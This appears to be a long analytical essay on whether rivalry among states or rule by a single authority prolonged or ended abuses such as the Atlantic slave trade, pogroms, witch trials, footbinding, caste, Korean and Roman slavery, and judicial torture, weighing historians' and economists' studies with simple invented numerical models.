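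A European king who gave up the slave trade risked losing revenue, but an African king who did so while his neighbours kept exchanging captives for guns risked seeing his own people sold. The historian Joseph Inikori estimated that West Africa imported between 283,000 and 394,000 guns a year from 1750 to 1807. Historians use the term *gun-slave cycle* for a suspected spiral in which guns help a state take captives, the captives buy more guns, and the neighbours must arm too. The economist Warren Whatley tested the idea in 2018 with eighteenth-century British trade records. He found that unusually large shipments of gunpowder led to more slave exports, which then drew in more gunpowder. He did not find the same effect when he replaced gunpowder with harmless goods.

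African states still had some choice. From the sixteenth century until the late seventeenth, the rulers of Benin restricted the sale of male captives to Europeans and sold pepper, ivory and cloth instead, and their kingdom survived. But Benin was strong and had other goods to sell, and a small kingdom next to a well-armed slaving state might have had neither advantage. Many African wars also had causes unrelated to the European slave trade, and the victors would have taken captives even without European buyers.

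### What happened when Britain stopped

By the 1780s British ships carried more slaves than those of any other nation, and a popular campaign was pressing Parliament to ban the trade. Liverpool merchants and West Indian planters replied that if Britain withdrew, the French, Dutch and Spanish would take its place, so Britain would lose money and sailors without making any African better off. William Pitt, the prime minister, answered in 1792 that the evil would never end if every nation waited for all the others, and that foreigners could make the same excuse by pointing to Britain. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson collected the crew lists of slave ships and argued from them that the trade killed more seamen than it trained.

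Rivalry also gave the campaigners an opportunity. In 1806, during the war with Napoleon, they backed a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to enemy colonies, because that supply helped France and its allies grow sugar. Parliament banned the rest of the British trade the next year.

Call the number of people whom British ships would have carried *N*, and let *d* be the share of them whom other nations carried instead. Abolition then spared (1 − *d*) × *N* people. The planters' argument assumed that *d* was close to 1. The database estimates how many people embarked under each flag, and these are the figures in thousands:

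| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 749 | 284 | 0 |
| Portuguese and Brazilian | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 |
| French | 433 | 136 | 68 |
| Spanish | 6 | 168 | 401 |
| United States | 67 | 110 | 2 |
| Dutch and Danish | 80 | 19 | under 1 |
| All | 2,009 | 1,877 | 1,771 |

Between the first period and the last, the number of people carried by Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian ships rose by about 1.02 million, while the number carried under all other flags fell by about 1.26 million. The rise offset four-fifths of the fall, so the whole trade shrank by only 12 percent. Traders took roughly 3.2 million people from Africa after Britain's ban, a quarter of all those ever taken.

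Four-fifths is a poor estimate of *d*, though. A slave revolution that began in 1791 destroyed France's richest colony, Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Planters in Cuba and Brazil expanded to fill the gap, and they would have bought more Africans whatever Parliament did. Britain also closed its own colonies to slave ships of every nation, so almost nobody replaced the British trade there. Without abolition, British ships would probably have carried a great many people to Trinidad and part of Guiana, which Britain had recently taken and where land was plentiful and planters badly wanted workers.

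Other effects push *d* up. The historians Paul Lovejoy and David Richardson found that the price of slaves on the African coast fell after 1807, so the remaining buyers paid less. British merchants also went on selling goods and lending money to foreign slavers, so a ship's flag is not a reliable guide to who profited. The planters were right that other nations would carry more people, but the ban almost certainly spared some people. Ending the trade took decades of British naval and diplomatic pressure on other governments.

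### Pogroms where rulers shared power

When the Black Death reached central Europe, Christians accused Jews of spreading it by poisoning wells. Between 1348 and 1350, mobs and town governments attacked most of the Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of territories in and around Germany under an elected emperor. The violence varied greatly from town to town. *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (Finley and Koyama, 2018) tested whether it was worse where rulers competed for authority.

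Their explanation starts with taxes on moneylending. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but let Jews do so, and rulers taxed the lenders heavily. The emperor regarded the Jews as his property and owed them protection in return, but in many towns a bishop or city council also claimed a share of the taxes. Suppose a community pays 10 coins a year in taxes and its goods would bring in 60 if seized. A ruler who expects to tax it for twenty years gives up 200 coins if he lets a mob destroy it for 60. A ruler who expects to lose the right to tax it in three years gets only 30 by protecting it, so he gains more by letting the mob attack. Fishermen who share a lake overfish it for similar reasons.

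Finley and Koyama used a reference work on medieval German Jewry to score 340 communities: 1 if the community escaped, 2 for expulsion, 3 for a few deaths, 4 for many deaths and 5 for the destruction of the whole community. Only 37 escaped. They then compared the 64 communities in places where the emperor's authority faced a challenger with the other 276, allowing for trade, farming, earlier pogroms and the timing of the plague. Scores were about 0.8 points higher in self-governing imperial cities, 1.1 higher in the seats of bishops and 1.2 higher in the seats of archbishops. Scores were about half a point lower in the lands of Charles IV's own family, the Luxembourgs, although that estimate is less certain. In the lands of the Habsburgs, the Luxembourgs' main competitors, scores were nearly a point higher, despite the duke's reputation as a protector of Jews.

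Individual cases fit too. Charles IV granted the archbishop of Trier the Jews' property and the debts owed to them if they were massacred, and a massacre followed. He promised the council of Nuremberg in advance that it would not be held responsible for any harm to the Jews there. In Strasbourg, the city's leaders formally condemned the Jews to death. Governments made these decisions, and Charles was selling rights over the Jews that he could no longer defend.

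The main weakness is that rulers were not assigned to towns at random. About 23 percent of the contested communities lay on a major trade route, compared with 9 percent of the others, and richer communities may have attracted more violence. Finley and Koyama control for this and calculate that unmeasured differences would need to matter at least four times as much as the measured ones to erase their result. But the calculation assumes even complete records would explain only about a fifth of the variation between towns, which seems a strong assumption for fourteenth-century violence.

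*Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) finds in city-level data that places with more plague deaths were less likely to persecute Jews. The paper argues that after a severe enough shock, Christians who depended on Jewish services had more reason to keep those services. If so, some of the protection came from neighbours and customers rather than from any ruler.

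Whether unity protected Jews also depended on the kind of unity. A king with secure control of his Jewish subjects could expel them all at once, as Edward I did in England in 1290 and Philip IV did in France in 1306. Finley and Koyama accept that powerful centralized states have persecuted and exterminated minorities, particularly in the twentieth century. If the study is right, political division made the German pogroms worse, but it also gave survivors somewhere to go. Many moved to Poland, whose king, Casimir, had tried to protect Jews during the plague.

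### Witches and rival churches

Medieval Europeans widely believed in witches, but before 1400 the Church tried almost nobody for witchcraft. Between about 1520 and 1700, courts tried at least 80,000 people and executed half of them. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, attribute this to competition between Catholics and Protestants. They argue that where one church was dominant, as in Spain, it could use inquisitors to eliminate its rivals. Where neither could do that, each tried to attract believers by publicly burning people convicted of witchcraft, to show that it protected people from the Devil.

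Such pressure was at work in 1628, when Catholic authorities in Bamberg and Würzburg were burning large numbers of supposed witches. Their Protestant neighbours in Wertheim petitioned the local count to prosecute more suspected witches, citing both places as examples, and he agreed. In Lutheran Saxe-Coburg, clergymen also pointed to Würzburg when they urged more arrests.

To test the idea, Leeson and Russ gathered records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They had no reliable figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they measured religious competition by counting 424 battles in Europe's religious wars from 1522 to 1654. Trials and battles both rose after the Reformation began, surged around 1555, when Lutheranism became legal in the Holy Roman Empire, and fell sharply after the Peace of Westphalia fixed each territory's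 religion in 1648. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people tried, or about 3 percent after adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of Europe. Trials were not associated with battles one or two decades later, which makes it less likely that some slow trend produced both.

Battles are a doubtful measure of competition for believers. Switzerland tried 9,796 people, more than any country except Germany, but had only four of the battles. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. Trials also peaked around 1590 and 1610, when fighting was relatively rare. Leeson and Russ describe those years as a religious cold war, which is plausible, but a count of battles can't measure a cold war. Where battles and trials did occur together, war may have caused trials by bringing hunger and disorder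 rather than by making churches compete.

Most major histories of witch-hunting reject religious conflict as the main cause, partly because most victims belonged to the same church as their prosecutors. This is less of a problem for Leeson and Russ than it appears, because they treat the trials as advertising, which does not need to hurt the competitor. Historians generally attribute witch-hunts to a combination of causes, including belief in a pact with the Devil, bad harvests and local quarrels. Rivalry between churches could be one of these causes without being the main one.

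A single church's monopoly could spare accused witches and still endanger other people. Portugal executed seven witches in all, but its inquisitors hunted people they suspected of secretly practising Judaism.

### Courts strong enough to refuse

Another explanation for the witch trials is weak central government. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, studied more than 2,000 French trials between 1550 and 1700. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, French judges could hardly ever convict a witch, because nobody could prove a deal with the Devil. The lawyer Jean Bodin, who wanted more prosecutions, complained that not one witch in a million would be punished under regular procedure. Local judges who gave in to frightened villagers therefore broke the rules. They used torture beyond its legal limits, and one relied on testimony from children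 as young as six.

The king's senior judges had less to fear from an angry village than local judges did, and more reason to worry about panics. A trial in one district spread rumours that set off accusations in the next. The local judge didn't have to deal with that disorder, but a central government had to deal with it everywhere. This is a benefit of having one authority over many courts, and the situation resembles the dilemma of the two crowns.

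Johnson and Koyama used taxes per person to estimate the strength of the courts. They reasoned that a government that wanted to collect more tax had to make its judges follow standard rules. A region whose taxes per person were higher by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, had about half as many trials. The study compares regions over time, so lasting regional differences can't easily explain the result. But taxes are an indirect measure of what judges did.

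Leeson and Russ retested the idea across countries. In one version, higher taxes went with fewer trials, and the effect was nearly as large as that of battles, but the link with taxes disappeared when they adjusted for population. However, their test covered only six countries and left out Germany, Switzerland and Scotland, where trials were most intense or most numerous. It also provides little evidence about what happened inside France. Scotland is harder for Johnson and Koyama to explain, because its trials were more centralized than France's, yet its courts tried 3,563 people out of a population of about 700,000.

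Even if Johnson and Koyama are right, they have not shown that a region needs a single ruler. France was one of many rival states, and its taxes rose largely because of foreign wars. On this account, those wars helped build a government that could restrain village judges. England's worst witch-hunt, in East Anglia in the 1640s, took place when civil war had broken down central authority. Both cases suggest that minorities needed a working state, and that a medium-sized one could be enough.

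### How constant war prepared Europeans for conquest

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman estimates that Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. He attributes this dominance to a *tournament*, a contest in which rulers spend heavily to win a prize such as territory or glory, and improve their weapons in the process.

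In a simple version of his model, two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. A ruler who goes to war pays a fixed amount *b* for an army and a tax system. He also chooses how many units of military strength to buy, at a cost per unit of *c₁* for ruler 1 and *c₂* for ruler 2. These unit costs are partly political, since taxes can provoke revolt. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total strength. If both fight, they buy a total of *P* / (*c₁* + *c₂*) units.

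With a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1 each, the two rulers buy 50 units in total. If the second ruler's unit cost rises to 4, the total falls to 20, of which he buys only 4, for 16. His one-in-five chance of the prize is worth 20 on average, so he expects to gain 4 before paying the fixed cost *b*. If *b* is more than 4, he doesn't fight. The stronger ruler then wins without a war, and neither side learns anything about fighting.

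Hoffman argues that this is why evenly matched rivals mattered. European kings fought often, could raise large sums, used gunpowder weapons and quickly copied each other's improvements. He calculates that the firing power of a French infantryman grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1600 and 1750, or roughly ninefold overall. Elsewhere at least one of these conditions was missing. China's emperors lacked such rivals, and early guns were of limited use against nomads. Japan made rapid progress with muskets during its civil wars, but that progress stopped when the Tokugawa ended the wars. Armed ships and modern fortresses then let small European forces hold positions thousands of miles from home.

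According to Koyama, Scheidel also links division to expansion through small trading states such as Genoa. An empire would probably have absorbed these states, which supplied much of the shipbuilding skill and seamanship for Atlantic voyages. Rome's professional navy patrolled against pirates and did not look for new lands.

J. C. Sharman, a political scientist, disputes much of the military explanation in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). Before the nineteenth century, he argues, Europeans in Asia and Africa were seldom stronger than the large states they met and often had to defer to them. Trading companies with small forces carried out much of the early expansion, with the help of local allies. In the Americas, diseases new to the inhabitants killed enormous numbers of people, and thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés in Mexico. If Sharman is right,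 Hoffman's tournament explains the conquests of the nineteenth century better than those of the sixteenth, and it would have little to do with the start of the slave trade, which depended on African sellers.

### Protection for insiders, harm for outsiders

Division may have protected Europeans at the expense of outsiders, by giving them both a refuge from bad kings and the means to dominate other peoples. The Atlantic slave trade is the best evidence. In *The Rise of African Slavery in the Americas* (2000), the historian David Eltis argues that it would have been cheaper to enslave and ship European convicts, vagrants and prisoners of war than Africans. Europeans did transport such people, but as servants or convicts for a term of years, and their children were free. In his view, Europeans had come to see one another as people nobody could enslave, and did not extend that idea to Africans.

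Rivalry may have helped to keep this rule in place, because a king who sold French prisoners into slavery could expect the French to do the same to his soldiers. In the Mediterranean, North African corsairs enslaved Christians and Christian states chained Muslims to galley oars, but both sides also ransomed and exchanged captives. An enslaved African on a Jamaican plantation had no ruler with a fleet to retaliate or pay for his return. So the protection depended less on the number of states than on whether a person's own state could retaliate.

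Defenders of division reply that unified empires treated outsiders just as badly. In 167 BCE, the year after Rome defeated Macedon and was left without an equal in the Mediterranean, its army reportedly enslaved 150,000 people in Epirus, in north-western Greece. The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Middle East from Baghdad, allowed landowners to use large gangs of slaves, many of them East African, on the salt flats of southern Iraq. The Qing destroyed the Zunghars at the height of Chinese unity. Sharman adds that the Ottomans, Mughals and Manchus were conquering large territories in the same centuries as the Europeans.

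This reply is strong against the claim that division creates the wish to exploit foreigners, but weaker against the claim that division made the exploitation larger and harder to stop. No empire before 1500 moved millions of people across an ocean, and when Britain gave up its share of the Atlantic slave trade, the Spanish and Portuguese shares grew. But the difference in scale is partly due to technology, since the Romans had no ships that could regularly cross the Atlantic. Nobody knows what a united Europe with such ships would have done, though it might have traded in slaves too, as Spain and Portugal did when one king ruled both.

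Empires sometimes turned outsiders into insiders. Koyama compares the Roman Republic to a gang that compensated its victims by enrolling them in the next robbery. Conquered Italians had to supply soldiers and shared in later plunder, and by 212 CE nearly every free person in the empire was a citizen. European states seldom offered anything comparable to the peoples they conquered overseas. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreigners left to conquer or enslave, but could still keep a class of outcasts, as the Tokugawa shoguns did.

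## Cruel institutions that lasted for centuries

Japan's government did not abolish outcast status until 1871, more than 250 years after the Tokugawa shoguns took power. According to the argument from rivalry, such abuses should last longer under one ruler than where several states compete. How much a ruler can do to end an abuse depends on what keeps it going.

Some abuses last because the state enforces them. Where judges torture suspects because the law requires it, a ruler can stop most of the torture by changing the law. Other abuses are customs that no family can drop alone, even if every family would like to, and a decree may achieve little against them. An economy can also depend on an abuse. Landowners who live off slaves will resist abolition, and a ruler usually needs their support to govern. Many abuses persist for more than one of these reasons, and the mix can change over time.

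### Korea's hereditary slaves

A single state ruled most of the Korean peninsula for more than nine centuries before 1894, and throughout that time some Koreans owned others. A law of 1039 gave a slave's child to the mother's owner. Under the Chosŏn dynasty, which took power in 1392, owners bought, sold and inherited slaves, called *nobi*. The historians Rhee Young-hoon and Yang Donghyu estimate that there were 3.5 million *nobi* in 1467, or 39 percent of the population.

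Some Korean scholars think "slave" is the wrong word for nobi, since they could own property, marry commoners and bring lawsuits. But a nobi who struck his owner faced beheading, while an owner who accidentally killed a disobedient nobi during a lawful punishment faced no penalty. A refugee who worked for a gentleman named O Hŭi-mun ran off with one of O's slaves. In 1597 O had the refugee flogged seventy or eighty times on the soles of his feet. The man died the next day, and O wrote in his diary that he felt a little uncomfortable.

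Slavery lasted in Korea because the elite's farms depended on it. In the early Chosŏn period, elite families were clearing new land and needed workers. Kings had reason to limit private slaveholding, because private slaves generally paid no taxes and owed no military service. In 1414 a ministry proposed limiting the highest royal relatives to 150 male slaves and commoners to 10. Officials who stood to lose slaves objected, and the court rejected the plan. The king sent only one magistrate to each county, who could do little without the local slaveholders. The government was also the largest slaveholder.

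Korean slavery also persisted despite outside influence. In 1300 the Mongol emperor of China, who was then Korea's overlord, pressed the Korean king to change the slave laws, but the king refused. Later kings kept hereditary slavery even though they found it awkward that ancient China, their model of good government, had not had it.

Slavery in Korea survived upheavals. When the king fled the Japanese invasion in 1592, the court's annals record that a crowd burned the offices that kept the slave records. During the wars some slaves bought their freedom with grain or earned it as soldiers. Afterwards the surviving landowners opened up abandoned fields and needed labour more than ever. In 1690, 44.6 percent of registered people in the district of Taegu were slaves. A column in The Korea Times (2023) nevertheless claims that Korea had the longest unbroken history of slaveholding in the world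 because no upheaval ever dislodged the owners, and treats this as evidence of how peaceful the country was. This is the same reasoning as the argument from rivalry, presented as praise.

By the 1780s the figure in Taegu was 16.5 percent. Landowners had run out of land to clear, the population had grown, and sharecroppers cost less than slaves, whom owners had to supervise and recapture if they fled. One family in Kwangju recovered only 8 of its 82 runaways. This fits Domar's idea that forced labor is most profitable when land is plentiful. In 1801 the government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves. The 1894 reform abolished slavery and banned the sale of people, but The Korea Times (2015) notes that the change was neither sudden nor complete. The cabinet that passed the reform had taken office after Japanese troops seized the royal palace.

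### Why banning footbinding failed

In later imperial times, most Chinese girls had their feet bound by their mothers from the age of about six or eight. A mother bent the four smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night to shape it into a point about four inches long. The pain lasted for years, and some girls developed gangrene or died. One historian guesses that a tenth of girls with bound feet died from it, though nobody kept records that could confirm this.

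The first clear reference to foot binding in China is an eleventh-century poem about a dancer. The custom spread from the palace to the upper classes and then down the social scale. In its early centuries China was divided between the Song dynasty and rivals to the north, and foot binding became normal under the unified Ming. In 1835 between 50 and 80 percent of women had bound feet, depending on the district. The Manchu conquerors did not bind their own daughters' feet. They banned the practice in 1665, with heavy penalties, but gave up three years later. An edict of 1847 also failed.

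Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains why by treating footbinding as a *convention*, a practice that each person follows because everyone else does, like driving on one side of the road. Parents bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry well. The scores below are for two families whose children might marry each other. They are invented, but they rank the outcomes in Mackie's order. Family A's score comes first.

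| | Family B binds | Family B does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| Family A binds | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Family A does not bind | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the families follow different customs, there is no marriage and both score 0. Both would be better off if neither bound its daughters' feet, because the daughters would be healthier and could do more work. But a family that stops while everyone else continues drops from 1 to 0. The two slave-trading crowns faced a different dilemma, because each gained by trading even if the other had stopped. Once families have given up binding, none gains by going back to it, so the new custom doesn't need to be enforced.

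With many families, the outcome depends on the share, *p*, that don't bind their daughters' feet. A family that doesn't bind can expect to score 2*p*, and a family that binds can expect 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one third. Below that point, binding scores higher, so the few families who don't bind will start to. Above it, binding does worse and worse as more families stop, and the custom collapses.

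A government can change a convention if people expect each other to obey. Mackie's example is Sweden, where drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right one morning in 1967. The Manchu court lacked the credibility to create that expectation when it banned footbinding. A Chinese father who obeyed the ban in 1665 had no reason to think his neighbours would, and a man from a family that ignored it might refuse to marry his daughter.

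Private associations did better. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Because members' children could marry each other, a society could succeed with far less than a third of the country on its side. Reformers also explained the harm and pointed out that no other country bound women's feet. In the table's terms, if their campaign raised the value of a marriage without binding from 2 to 4, the tipping point would fall from a third to a fifth. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members, and the new republic banned footbinding in 1912. In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must refer to successive groups of girls, since grown women's feet could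 not recover.

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the reform societies ended footbinding. The rural women in her surveys almost never remembered hearing any propaganda against it. She found that footbinding was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as spinning and weaving, and that it declined as factory cloth made this work unprofitable. Mackie answers that the reformers may have reached villages indirectly, and that a change in wages alone would not explain why footbinding disappeared for good when other customs came and went. Both could be right, because the loss of this work could have pushed the convention past its tipping point. Mackie's account of the pledge has some independent support. He had predicted that similar pledges would work against female genital cutting, and villages in Senegal that had never heard of his article used them for that purpose.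 Mackie reports that the idea spread to their neighbours.

Koreans, Japanese and Manchus did not bind feet, and for centuries Chinese people took this difference as a sign of their own refinement. Footbinding began to embarrass them only after China had lost wars to visibly stronger foreign powers that did not practice it.

### Caste across many kingdoms

India is the hardest case for the argument from rivalry. Caste divides people into hereditary groups that mostly marry within themselves, and it treated the people at the bottom as polluting. Around 400 CE the Chinese pilgrim Faxian wrote that such people lived outside the towns and struck a piece of wood when they entered one, so others could keep away.

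Genetic evidence gives a rough date for when marriage between groups in India became rare. When two populations mix, their children inherit long stretches of chromosome from each, and every later generation breaks these into shorter pieces, so shorter pieces mean the mixing happened longer ago. *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India* (Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to 73 groups and found that two ancestral populations mixed widely between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago. After that, people married mostly within their own group, a practice called *endogamy*, and rarely even into closely related groups. Live Science's *Genetic Study Reveals Origin of India's Caste System* also draws on ancient texts and concludes that caste divisions became strict about two thousand years ago.

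A larger study, *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* (Kerdoncuff, Skov and colleagues, 2024), also supports the shift. It sequenced 2,762 Indian genomes and found that the average Indian had inherited identical DNA from both parents over about 29 centimorgans, compared with 6 for Europeans and East Asians. Most of these stretches were short, which suggests that they came from small groups marrying among themselves for a very long time rather than from marriages between close cousins.

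Priests and shared religious texts seem a more likely cause of caste endogamy in India than a ruler's decree. *Genomic reconstruction of the history of extant populations of India* (Basu, Sarkar-Roy and Majumder, 2016) dates the shift to endogamy to about 70 generations ago, mainly among upper castes and speakers of Indo-European languages. The paper suggests, in a passage quoted by the genetics blog Dienekes (2016), that the shift may have come by decree under the Gupta emperors, who ruled from 319 to 550 CE. However, the date depends on the length of a generation. At 22.5 years, 70 generations lead back to about 440, during Gupta rule, but at 28 years they lead back to about 50 CE, and at 18 years to about 750. The Guptas also did not directly govern the far south, yet upper castes there changed at about the same time as those in other regions.

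India was divided among several kingdoms for most of the next two thousand years, but their rivalry did not end caste. A family that fled to a neighboring kingdom found much the same rules there. In 1976 the economist George Akerlof suggested how such a system could survive even if many people disliked it. If a community shuns anyone who breaks the rules, and anyone who deals with the rule-breaker, then even people who despise the rules are better off obeying them.

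The cruelty lasted too, though the genetic studies provide little evidence of it because they measure who had children with whom. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, across a larger population than any earlier Indian ruler had governed. In a national survey of 2011–12, about 27 percent of households still admitted to practising it in some form, and only about 5 percent of marriages were between people of different castes.

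### Roman slavery and the end of the western empire

Roman emperors could change the law for about sixty million people at once. None tried to abolish slavery, but several limited what owners could do to slaves. Claudius freed sick slaves whose owners had abandoned them. In the second century Antoninus Pius made an owner who killed his own slave without cause as liable as if he had killed someone else's. He also let slaves who fled from cruelty to a statue of the emperor be sold to a new owner. But in 319 Constantine ruled that an owner was not guilty if a slave died after an ordinary beating. An older law also remained in force, under which the state tortured and executed the slaves of a household if one of them murdered the master. In 61 CE the state executed about 400 people for one such murder.

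In *Slavery in the Late Roman World* (2011), Kyle Harper estimates that the empire still had about five million slaves in the fourth century, around a tenth of its population. Earlier historians thought slavery had faded once Rome stopped conquering and the supply of captives dried up, but Harper argues that most slaves were by then born into slavery, while others came from traders or had been abandoned as infants. Rich families kept slaves because their estates sold wine, oil and grain across the Mediterranean. As the western empire broke up in the fifth century, that market shrank and many of the great fortunes disappeared. On this account, slavery declined in the west because fewer people could make money from owning slaves, and nobody freed them as a class.

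Slavery outlasted the Roman Empire in the west. In England, about a tenth of the people recorded in Domesday Book in 1086 were slaves. In the east, where the empire survived, slavery went on for centuries. Both halves were Christian and had inherited the same laws, so the contrast supports Harper's view that slavery declined in the west for economic reasons.

### Did ordinary people gain from collapse?

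In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest, mostly through the threat of violence. He argues more broadly that the collapse of such societies often went better for the general population than for the richest 1 percent. This can sound strange because, as the forum post *The people's history of collapse* explains, most of what we know about collapses comes from emperors, nobles and other literate people, who had the most to lose. According to The Tyee (2025), Kemp holds that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell.

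Skeletons are Kemp's main evidence about people who left no writing. In his essay *The rewards of ruin*, he explains that damaged bones suggest disease or violence, decayed teeth suggest a starchy diet, and height reflects food and illness in childhood. Using measurements of more than 9,000 skeletons, the economists Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten found in 2005 that Europeans' heights stagnated in the Roman period and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. A 2008 study of about a thousand skeletons from central Italy, by Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi, found that people of the Roman period were roughly two centimetres shorter than those who lived there before or after them.

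The increase in height after the empire fell is decent evidence that many Romans grew up ill or poorly fed, but weaker evidence that the fall was good for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten families live in a valley that can feed only seven well. If war and plague kill three families, the children of the other seven will grow taller. The average height will rise, but it won't count the families who died. Roman towns were also crowded and unhealthy, so their decline would have made children taller whoever governed. Migration may have added taller people from the north. The sample is uneven too, because many Romans cremated their dead until the second century.

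Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, weighs the evidence differently in ACOUP's *Rome* (2022). He thinks economics and population are decisive because they show what the collapse was like for most people, who left no letters. He accepts that people probably grew taller and healthier after the collapse, but many other signs of well-being became much worse. Good pottery and tiled roofs had reached modest Roman households, and in much of the west they vanished.

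Kemp's claim is also easy to overstate. A peasant can lose less than a senator in a collapse and still end up worse off. China seems to have lost more than half of its people when the Han fell, and it isn't obvious that any gain in the height of the survivors' children makes up for that. *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review in Peace Magazine, says the book covers more than 300 states, but notes Kemp's admission that 99.99 percent of the people of those millennia are missing from the record. Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be worse than any earlier one. His case is strongest on Roman slavery, because the end of the empire removed much of the demand for slaves.

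### Torture in Europe and China

Judicial torture is the best test of the argument from rivalry, because divided Europe and imperial China both practised it and later abolished it by law.

In much of continental Europe from the thirteenth century, a judge could not convict someone of a serious crime without two eyewitnesses or a confession. If the evidence was strong but fell short of this, he could order torture. The rule spread across dozens of independent states and lasted for more than five hundred years. Prussia abolished torture completely in 1754, followed by Saxony and Denmark in 1770, Austria in 1776, France in two steps in 1780 and 1788, Tuscany in 1786, Russia in 1801 and Bavaria in 1806. The Swiss canton of Glarus did not abolish it until 1851.

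One explanation for why so many governments abolished torture within about fifty years of each other is that ideas crossed borders. In 1764 Cesare Beccaria, who lived in Milan under Austrian rule, published an attack on torture anonymously in Tuscany, and a French translation soon made it famous. The legal historian John Langbein doubts that writers mattered so much. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) he showed that seventeenth-century judges had already begun to impose lesser punishments, such as forced labour, on strong evidence without a confession. By the time kings abolished torture, their courts could manage without it. This may explain why torture became easy to abolish, but not why so many governments acted at about the same time.

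China's law also put great weight on confession. The Tang code of 653 allowed torture but limited it to three sessions and a total of 200 blows. Qing magistrates used presses that crushed the ankles or fingers. The imperial court forbade most judicial torture only in 1905, on the advice of the legal reformers Shen Jiaben and Wu Tingfang, and kept an exception for some capital cases. It had a strong motive for reform, because foreigners in China answered to their own countries' courts, and Britain had promised in 1902 to give up this privilege once China reformed its laws.

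Prussia abolished torture 151 years before China, and even Glarus did so 54 years before. But having many governments does not by itself shorten the average wait. Suppose each state has a 1 percent chance of abolishing torture in any year. A single state would take 100 years on average. If twenty states acted independently, the first would abolish it after about five or six years and the last after about 360, but the average would still be 100. Division helps people in the slower states only if their rulers copy the faster ones. European rulers evidently did copy one another, and a king who abolished torture could win a reputation as an enlightened monarch without losing any revenue.

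They copied each other less readily where their subjects were not Europeans. In 1855 a British commission in Madras found that local police and tax collectors working under the East India Company routinely tortured people.

### The cases side by side

| Abuse | One ruler or many | What kept it going | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean slavery | One state, next to a stronger one | The economy, backed by law | 855 years from the law of 1039 | Cheaper labour, then a decree in 1894 |
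| Footbinding | Mostly one | Custom, perhaps also home textile work | About 900 years | Pledges, factory cloth, foreign prestige |
| Caste and untouchability | Mostly many | Custom | About 1,900 years so far | Illegal since 1950, but not ended |
| Roman slavery, in the west | One | The economy, backed by law | About 600 years on a large scale | Shrinking markets as the empire broke up |
| Torture in Europe | Many | The state | Just over 500 years in the first states to abolish it, about 600 in the last | Decrees that rulers copied from each other |
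| Torture in China | Mostly one | The state | At least 1,252 years | A decree in 1905, under foreign pressure |

The durations are only as accurate as their starting dates. Korean slavery is much older than the law of 1039, and torture in China is older than the Tang code. The cases are also famous because they lasted, so they would not include an abuse that an emperor ended after ten years.

The longest-lived abuse in the table persisted mostly under many rulers, so the number of rulers alone is a poor guide to how long a cruelty will last. Rivalry between states seems to have helped most in ending torture, which rulers could abolish by changing their courts' rules. It did little against caste, because rival kingdoms had the same custom. Rival states also kept profitable forced labour going in the Atlantic slave trade and on the estates east of the Elbe.

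The argument from rivalry is stronger on how abuses ended. In all three East Asian cases, the final change came after stronger foreign states had humiliated or occupied the country. Roman slavery shrank in the west when the empire broke up. The table's closest case to abolition by a secure ruler acting alone is the Korean decree of 1801, which freed the government's slaves but not privately owned ones.

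## Abolition by emperors and hegemons

In 1801 the Korean court freed the government's slaves throughout the country with one order. Advocates of the argument from order think a single authority could end many other abuses in the same way, because no rival state would gain by keeping them.

That works only if the ruler wants to end the abuse, his officials and subjects obey, and his successors keep the order in force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ruler in five wants to end a certain abuse, half of such orders take effect, and half of those outlast the ruler. Then one reign in twenty produces a lasting reform, and if reigns last twenty years, the average wait is 400 years. Kings of small states have the same trouble with officials and heirs, so this calculation doesn't favour divided systems, but it does show that a ruler's wide reach helps little if he seldom uses it well.

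### Ashoka's edicts

Ashoka, the third king of the Mauryan dynasty, ruled most of India until 232 BCE. Eight years after his coronation he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast. By his own account the war killed 100,000 people and his army deported 150,000 more. He announced his remorse and had moral instructions carved on rocks and pillars, which survive at more than thirty places. Dhammika translates them into English in *The Edicts of King Asoka*.

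Ashoka forbade animal sacrifice. Twenty-six years after his coronation he also protected a long list of wild creatures, along with every four-footed animal that was "neither useful nor edible", which excluded most of the animals people had a reason to kill. He banned slaughtering pregnant or nursing goats, sheep and pigs, and castrating bulls on certain holy days. He kept the death penalty but gave condemned prisoners three days in which their relatives could appeal. He knew that some of his judges jailed and even killed innocent people, and sent inspectors to check on them at least every five years.

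Almost all the evidence that anyone obeyed Ashoka comes from Ashoka himself. He admitted that his regulations, including those on animals, had little effect, and wrote that persuasion had done much more. He may have overrated persuasion, because he also claimed that people in the Greek kingdoms far to the west were following his teaching, and no surviving Greek writer mentions this.

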